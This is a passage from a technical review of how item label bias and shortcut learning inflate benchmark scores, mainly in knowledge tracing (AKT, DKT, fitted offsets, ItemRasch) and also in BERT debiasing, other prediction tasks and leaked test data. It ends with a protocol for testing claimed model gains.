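On MNLI, ordinary BERT scored 3.2 for word overlap and eight debiased versions scored 3.6 to 4.9, where a higher score means the shortcut is easier to read from the model. The debiased versions were also more accurate on the relevant non-entailed HANS pairs, at 53% to 75% compared with 39% for ordinary BERT. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened one debiasing method, the shortcut became even easier to read. However, two debiased models trained on SNLI had slightly lower overlap scores than ordinary BERT.

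A model does not necessarily use a shortcut that can be read from its representations. It may need to detect word overlap in order to discount it, just as a knowledge-tracing model needs the difficulty of past questions to judge a student's ability. Mendelson and Belinkov also say that the extra information is not necessarily harmful. But their results show that a model can score better on a challenge set and still encode the shortcut.

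Some later methods try to make biases harder to read from the vectors. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports that its method, DCT, did this for several biases, while the other methods it tested made them easier to read. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) propose InterpoLL, which sorts training examples by whether a small model gets them right, since those it gets right probably fit a shortcut and those it gets wrong probably don't. During training, InterpoLL mixes the vector of each example in the first group with up to an equal share of the vector of a random example from the second group that has the same label. This mixing weakens the link between shortcut and label.

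| Training method for BERT | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Readability of word overlap | Readability of negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 2.7 | 2.5 |

InterpoLL did best on HANS and lost almost nothing on MNLI. Its readability scores were about the same as ordinary BERT's, given the variation between runs, so it didn't strengthen the shortcuts, but it didn't clearly remove them either. It raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 72.4% on GLUE-X, which tests models on data outside their training sources, while three other debiasing methods gained at most 0.6 points. GLUE-X isn't built around one reversed shortcut, so guessing against the training data is unlikely to explain the gain.

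The method may transfer poorly to knowledge tracing, where many of the answers that a weak model mispredicts are slips or lucky guesses. Mixing them into other examples would add noise.

### Changing the prediction or changing the model

Some of these methods change only how a model's output becomes a prediction, others change what the model learns, and a few do both.

| Method | Changes after training | Changes during training |
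|---|---|---|
| Log-odds correction | Subtracts the item's log-odds | None |
| CORE and CF-VQA | Subtract the question's direct effect | Add separate networks and losses |
| DisKT | None | Builds a subtraction into the network |
| Product of experts | Drops the partner | Adds a biased partner |
| InterpoLL | None | Mixes the vectors of different examples |
| Rebalanced negatives | None | Replace some of the training data |

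Changing how a model is trained doesn't guarantee that it learns more of the intended signal, since a product of experts may do little more than correct the model's predictions. The most convincing evidence comes from tests where adjusting for item averages can't help, such as tests on new items. The microRNA network did better on unseen families after retraining on rebalanced data, although its new training set differed in other ways too. InterpoLL's gain on GLUE-X is similar evidence for language tasks.

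For knowledge tracing, the most direct test would be to compare the within-question AUC of Cui and colleagues' DKT-CORE with that of a plain DKT that receives the same question embeddings. ASSIST17 would suit this comparison best. Any difference would have to come from what the networks had learned, because DKT-CORE's subtraction doesn't change within-question AUC.

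## Do reported improvements survive when the bias is removed?

Some reported improvements survive when item label bias is removed, but they often shrink. Removing the bias lowers nearly every model's score, but the best model still ranks first on several tasks. In knowledge tracing, much of AKT's lead over DKT comes from better information about how hard each question is. But deep models also predict students' answers better than predictions based only on question difficulty and students' overall ability.

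### Inflated scores and inflated gains

In the three-question example, the table of question averages was right 73.3% of the time, the older model 75%, and the newer one 77%. Subtracting the table's score leaves 1.7 points for the older model and 3.7 for the newer one. This makes the newer model look more than twice as good, but the difference is still two points, and the subtraction doesn't show where they came from. The normalised R² used for drug response has the same limitation. It rescales every model's score by the same baseline, so it can't change their order.

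A model's own score without the context is more useful because it differs from model to model. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on questions like those in VSI-Bench, its score rose almost as much without the video as with it, so only 1.6 points of the gain clearly required the video. On their debiased version of the benchmark, 5.7 points of the gain did. This split is rough, since a model that has the video may use it on questions it could also have guessed.

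Knowledge-tracing models may behave oddly without a history, so a better test is to give both models equally good information about the items. For each question, the researcher adds an offset to each model's log-odds, fitted on answers that neither model saw in training. The offsets are fitted separately for each model, using the same method and the same answers, because identical offsets would double-count the question averages in a model that had already learned them. Any part of the lead that disappears came from item information, and the rest probably comes from the context.

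The example with strong and weak students and one easy and one hard question shows how this works.

| Predictor | AUC | AUC with fitted offsets | Complete model's lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student type only | 0.576 | 0.891 | 0.315, 0 |
| Question averages | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.037, 0.037 |
| Complete model | 0.891 | 0.891 | |

The fitted offsets for the student-type predictor are about +2.0 for the easy question and −1.6 for the hard one. With these offsets, the predictor ranks all the answers in the same order as the complete model, so its whole deficit came from lacking information about the questions. Offsets don't improve the table of averages, so the complete model's lead over it must come from information about students. Within-question AUC, which offsets can't change, supports the same conclusion. It is 0.648 for both predictors that use student type and 0.5 for the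 table.

### Correcting five trained models

Yan and colleagues came close to running this test, although their aim was to improve models already in use. They fitted their per-question correction to five trained models on later answers, then tested it on later answers still. The correction is

offset = Σ(r − p) / (1 + Σp(1 − p))

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, p is the model's prediction, and the sums run over the later answers to that question. Suppose a model predicts 60% every time for a question that students get right 75% of the time. With 48 answers, the offset is 7.2 / 12.5 = 0.58, which raises the prediction to 73%. With four answers it is 0.6 / 1.96 = 0.31, and the prediction rises only to 67%. A final step rescales all the predictions together.

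The table gives AUC before and after correction. The corrected scores are for a version with a flexible final rescaling, and the main version averages up to 0.5 points higher. The LPKT model has parameters for each question, and Algebra combines three releases of data from a maths tutor.

| Model | ASSIST17 | Eedi | ASSIST09 | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKT | 0.719, 0.731 | 0.773, 0.771 | 0.693, 0.711 | 0.817, 0.824 |
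| DKT | 0.699, 0.731 | 0.721, 0.763 | 0.699, 0.712 | 0.825, 0.841 |
| LPKT | 0.686, 0.723 | 0.659, 0.725 | 0.710, 0.730 | 0.816, 0.837 |
| DKVMN | 0.684, 0.720 | 0.722, 0.764 | 0.682, 0.703 | 0.818, 0.837 |
| SAKT | 0.619, 0.679 | 0.720, 0.762 | 0.608, 0.651 | 0.792, 0.821 |
| Best minus worst (points) | 10.0, 5.2 | 11.4, 4.6 | 10.2, 7.8 | 3.4, 2.0 |

The gap between the best and worst models narrowed on all four datasets, by more than half on Eedi. AKT's lead over DKT disappeared on ASSIST17 and fell from 5.3 points to 0.8 on Eedi. On the other two datasets, AKT wasn't ahead of DKT to begin with. Otherwise, the order hardly changed, though LPKT overtook AKT on Algebra. SAKT is still five points behind the leaders on ASSIST17, so poor question averages explain only part of its weakness.

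Yan and colleagues also replaced the trained model with a constant prediction on ASSIST17, so that the predictions depended only on the question offsets. This item-only baseline had an AUC of 0.654, higher than uncorrected SAKT's. The corrected AKT and DKT are about 0.08 above it, similar to the gap between the deep models and the question baseline in Cui and colleagues' ASSIST17 results.

Two control experiments suggest that offsets don't raise scores automatically. Route offsets raised AUC by two to three points in models that predict flight delays without parameters for individual routes. But on film ratings, where the models already had a vector for each film, one model gained 0.02 points and the other lost 0.4.

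The correction probably didn't equalise the item information completely. On ASSIST17, the average gain was 1.2 points with a tenth of the correction data, 2.8 with half and 3.7 with all of it, so more data might have narrowed the gaps further. On Algebra, a quarter of the test answers were to questions with no correction data. The remaining leads may therefore come partly from item information.

LPKT was 11 points behind AKT on Eedi when the data was split by time, but *simpleKT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUC of 0.80 for both models on data from the same platform split by student. Part of what the correction fixed was therefore probably poor generalization to later data, a problem that wouldn't affect an ordinary benchmark score.

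### Giving every model a difficulty parameter

Another way to equalise the information is to add it before training. *Context-Aware Attentive Knowledge Tracing* (2020), which introduced AKT, gave AKT's difficulty parameters to the older models and split the data by student. The table gives AUC without and with these parameters.

| Model | ASSISTments2009 | ASSISTments2017 |
|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.817, 0.818 | 0.726, 0.754 |
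| DKVMN | 0.809, 0.824 | 0.707, 0.763 |
| SAKT | 0.752, 0.778 | 0.657, 0.714 |
| AKT | 0.817, 0.835 | 0.728, 0.770 |

On ASSISTments2017, the complete AKT beats plain DKT by 4.4 points, but only by 1.6 when DKT also has difficulty parameters. Adding these parameters to DKVMN cuts AKT's lead over it from 6.3 points to 0.7. The parameters therefore account for almost two thirds of the first lead and nearly nine tenths of the second. On ASSISTments2009, adding them to DKT barely changes AKT's lead, from 1.8 points to 1.7. But that dataset repeats an answer for each of a question's concepts, and Badran and Preisach describe how this lets results leak from one step to the next.

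Without difficulty parameters, AKT and DKT perform almost equally on both datasets. When both have them, AKT does better, so it seems to make better use of them. AKT may just estimate question averages more accurately, or it may use the difficulty of past questions to interpret a student's history, which would be a real improvement in knowledge tracing. Offsets fitted after training would help distinguish these explanations, because they supply averages for the next question without changing how the model processes the history. In Yan and colleagues' results for ASSIST17, DKT caught up with AKT when given such offsets. This favours the first explanation, though only for data split by time.

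simpleKT combines an ordinary attention layer with a difficulty vector for each question. It beat DKT by 1.0 to 3.5 points on the four datasets that label both questions and concepts. When the study removed the difficulty vectors, simpleKT lost 2.1 to 3.9 points and fell below DKT on all four. Its lead therefore depended on the vectors, and the attention layer alone had no advantage over DKT's recurrent network. The study didn't add the same vectors to DKT, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain if both models had them.

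### Gains over difficulty and ability combined

Jiang and colleagues tested whether deep models beat a baseline that already accounts for question difficulty and student ability. Their study is the best evidence that the models learn something beyond these two quantities. They also broke the results down by how predictable the answers were.

They first measured predictability with *context tree weighting*, a data compression method. Their version predicts an answer from the current question and up to five previous questions and answers. The classical method counts how often each outcome followed a given recent sequence, then estimates the chance of a correct answer as (correct + ½) / (total + 1). For example, three correct answers out of four give an estimate of 0.7. The method then combines estimates from sequences of different lengths.

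Jiang and colleagues measured each prediction's uncertainty in bits and sorted the answers into five bands. The top band, from 0.8 to 1 bit, contains answers with a predicted chance of being correct between about 24% and 76%. It holds 75% of the answers in NIPS Task 3/4, a maths dataset from Eedi, and 56% of those in Algebra 2005.

To check the measure, they applied it to two artificial sequences, each about half correct. It averaged 0.99 bits for random answers and 0.32 bits when each answer had a 95% chance of repeating the previous one.

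On the real data, adding a neural correction to the context tree's predictions raised accuracy by 8.9 points in the top band on NIPS Task 3/4 and by 2.8 on Algebra 2005, but by less than half a point in each of the two lowest bands. We can't tell from these gains how much comes from the item and how much from the context, because the neural network may simply have estimated question difficulty better than the context tree did.

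The second reference, ItemRasch, deals with this more directly. It starts from a smoothed average for each question and adds a running estimate of the student's ability, θ:

p = σ(log-odds of the question's average + θ)

θ starts at zero and changes after each answer by (r − p) / λ, where λ starts at 1 and grows by p(1 − p) with every answer. If a new student misses a question that 90% of students get right, θ falls to −0.83, and the predicted chance on a question of average 50% drops to 30%. If the missed question was one that only 20% get right, the prediction drops only to 46%. ItemRasch had a lower log loss than the context tree on both datasets. (Log loss is the cross-entropy of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.)

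Jiang and colleagues then compared ItemRasch with a model that adds a simpleKT network to the context tree. This time they defined the bands by ItemRasch's uncertainty. The table shows the model's improvement over ItemRasch, with 95% intervals for accuracy in the top band.

| | NIPS Task 3/4 | Algebra 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain, top band (points) | 4.2 (4.1 to 4.3) | 7.9 (7.7 to 8.1) |
| Change in log loss, top band | −0.039 | −0.101 |
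| Accuracy gain, most predictable fifth of answers | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy gain, least predictable fifth | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Test answers to questions absent from training | 1% | 47% |

AKT, simpleKT and a related model, stableKT, also beat ItemRasch in its top band on both datasets. The result held across 25 combinations of ItemRasch's two settings, with gains of 4.1 to 4.5 points on NIPS Task 3/4 and 7.5 to 9.9 on Algebra 2005. Students new to the platform can't explain the result either, since over 92% of the answers in the top band came after a student's first 20 answers.

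The smaller gain, on NIPS Task 3/4, is more convincing. That dataset has about 1,500 answers per question, so ItemRasch's averages are already precise and improving them could hardly add four points. On Algebra 2005, nearly half the test answers are to questions with no training data, for which ItemRasch uses the overall average. Its accuracy deficit in the top band was even larger on those questions, at 11.7 points, and some of that may come from the other model's better estimates of their difficulty.

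Accuracy improved most on the least predictable answers, which isn't surprising because a small change in probability can reverse a prediction only when the reference is near 50%. If the reference gives a student a 95% chance of answering correctly, even a much better model will rarely have reason to predict "incorrect". But log loss doesn't depend on the 50% threshold, and it improved in each fifth of the answers, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the gains.

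ItemRasch is also a fairly simple baseline. It estimates a single ability for each student across all concepts, and its updates shrink as answers accumulate, so the estimate is slow to reflect new learning. It also doesn't adjust a question's average for which students answered it. Deep models can gain by tracking concepts separately or by giving recent answers more weight, which is what knowledge tracing is meant to do. A better statistical model might do the same and close part of the gap.

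Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty measures depend on the reference model and are not a lower limit on error. They also note that their five rounds of testing shared training data, so the intervals reflect how much results varied between rounds, not how much they would vary with new questions or students.

The study compares models with a reference, so it can't show that a newer model's lead over an older one is real. On NIPS Task 3/4, simpleKT and AKT beat ItemRasch where answers are hard to predict, but simpleKT no longer outperformed DKT on the same data without its difficulty vectors. So deep models can learn a good deal from students' histories even when the differences between them come mainly from question difficulty.

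### Does the order of models change?

On Cui and colleagues' balanced tests, AKT leads DKT by 5.8 points of AUC on ASSIST09 and 3.9 on EdNet, but trails by 0.5 on ASSIST17. In the paper that introduced AKT, its lead on the ordinary version of ASSIST17 was 4.4 points. A balanced test lowers the score of a model that uses question averages, so the reversal would be weak evidence by itself. But difficulty parameters and fitted offsets also removed most or all of AKT's lead on ASSIST17.

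The ranking of models on ASSIST09 is less reliable. SAINT had the highest AUC (0.687) of the six uncorrected models on the balanced test, but the lowest (0.696) of the 12 models scored on the ordinary test in the simpleKT study. This large change in rank may reflect differences in training or the difficulty of balancing questions with very few answers, as well as answer bias.

The next table compares results across tasks. Some of the debiased tests use new items and others rebalance or filter the original ones, so the tests are not equivalent.

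| Task and study | Headline score | Item-only baseline | Debiased score | Did the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tracing, ASSIST17 (Cui and colleagues) | AUC 0.755, average of three models | 0.678 | 0.665, balanced answers | No: AKT lost its lead over DKT |
| Protein pairs (Bernett and colleagues) | 98% accuracy, median on HUANG | 93%, estimated | 50% to 56%, gold standard | Yes for PIPR and the newer DCAPPI; the original six were too close to chance to rank |
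| Drug–protein binding (Chatterjee and colleagues) | AUC 0.95, MolTrans | 0.86 | 0.58, new molecules | No: MolTrans lost its lead over DeepPurpose |
| MicroRNA binding (Sammut and colleagues) | Average precision 0.89 | About 0.75 | 0.77, corrected negatives | No: the top two swapped |
| Drug response (Branson and colleagues) | R² 0.74, within cell lines | 0.64 | 0.25, within drugs | Yes: DeepTTA stayed ahead |
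| Language inference, SNLI (Gururangan and colleagues) | 86.5% accuracy | 67.0% | 72.7%, hard examples | Yes, with a larger lead |
| Questions about images (Goyal and colleagues) | 60.4% accuracy | 48.2% | 54.2%, balanced test | Yes, with a slightly larger lead |
| Questions about videos (Brown and colleagues) | 57.1, trained model | 44.7, same model without video | 48.7, filtered questions | Mostly: the top two stayed, and fifth place rose to third |
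| Fake news (Verma) | F1 0.999, DistilBERT | 100% accuracy | F1 0.69, new topics | No: DistilBERT fell behind a word-counting model |

The protein figures come from different datasets.

The models kept their order on about half the tasks. That share can't be generalized, because researchers are more likely to run and publish such tests where they suspect a problem. But the table does show that an improvement can be real even when scores fall sharply. DIIN's score on SNLI fell by almost 14 points on the hard examples, while its lead over the older DAM nearly doubled.

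Models trained on the same data can all learn the same averages, so the bias tends to raise all their scores. It can put one model ahead when that model has better access to the items or learns them more exactly. AKT has a parameter for each question, and DistilBERT probably learned the publishers' styles more closely than the word-counting model did. The two microRNA models that swapped places had been only two points apart.

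A change in ranking after filtering isn't always evidence about the shortcut. In Brown and colleagues' comparison of seven video models, InternVL3-9B moved from fifth place to third after filtering and led InternVL2.5-26B by 3.1 points. It led by the same margin on the filtered questions when neither model was given the video, so its higher rank doesn't indicate better use of the video. The filter had changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of one type and 2% of another.

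Filters can also disagree about which questions are biased. Brown and colleagues tried two automatic methods on VSI-Bench. One removed 200 questions and the other removed 1,000, but they had only 68 in common. Some disagreement was likely because the methods ranked questions differently, but it means a small change in a model's rank may depend on the choice of filter.

Leaked test answers can reorder models more drastically, because they help only the models trained on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four language models no credit for test questions that had leaked into their training. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base dropped from first place to last as its average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and its score on one coding benchmark fell from 100% to 4%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base each lost only about 1.4 points on average. The adjusted score is too harsh a measure of ability,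 since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway.

Software errors can also inflate benchmark scores. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison of 15 models on ASSIST2015, ATKT had an AUC of 0.807 and no other model exceeded 0.728. A version labelled ATKTFix scored 0.721, so the original's lead most likely came from a mistake in its code.

### A protocol for testing a claimed gain

The following steps are for knowledge tracing, but most of them apply to any task with recurring items.

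1. Score both models in the same way. Hide a question's answer until the model has made all its predictions for that question, and give both models histories with the same number of questions, as Badran and Preisach recommend.
2. Report a smoothed item-only baseline on the same test answers.
3. Give the older model the same item information as the newer one, then retrain and tune it. *Back to the Basics* (2016) shows why the choice of opponent matters. DKT's advantage of about 20 points of AUC over the best earlier results disappeared against item-response models.
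4. Fit smoothed offsets for each model on the same set-aside answers and compare the models again. These answers should come from the same period as the test, or the offsets will also correct for changes over time. Smoothing is essential when data are sparse. On ASSIST09, Yan and colleagues' smoothed offsets added 2.8 points on average, and a simpler method without such smoothing added only 0.02.
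5. Compare within-item AUC, which the offsets can't change. If the newer model leads there too, it is better at distinguishing between students who face the same question.
6. If the test removes biased questions, also remove the same number at random, many times. Brown and colleagues did this and found that random removal left the gap between scores with and without video almost unchanged, while their own filter widened it.
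7. Calculate an interval for the difference between the models by resampling items.

The last step starts by drawing as many questions as the test contains, with replacement, and keeping every answer to each question drawn. Both models are then scored on this sample, and the difference is recorded. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Both models must use the same samples so that an unusually easy or hard set of questions affects them equally.

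Resampling individual answers would usually make the interval too narrow, because a model's errors on answers to the same question are related. Suppose each question has 60 test answers, and the difference between the two models' errors has a correlation of 0.05 among answers to the same question. The variance of the average difference is then 1 + 59 × 0.05 = 3.95 times what it would be for independent answers, so the correct interval is about twice as wide. The same students also appear repeatedly, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation by resampling students and report the wider of the two intervals.

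Such intervals are still rare. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) cites FEV-Bench, a forecasting benchmark that publishes them and where the gaps between the top models are often too small to distinguish from chance. AKT's remaining lead of 0.7 points over DKVMN on ASSISTments2017 could also be too small, since AKT's score varied by about 0.3 points between rounds of testing.
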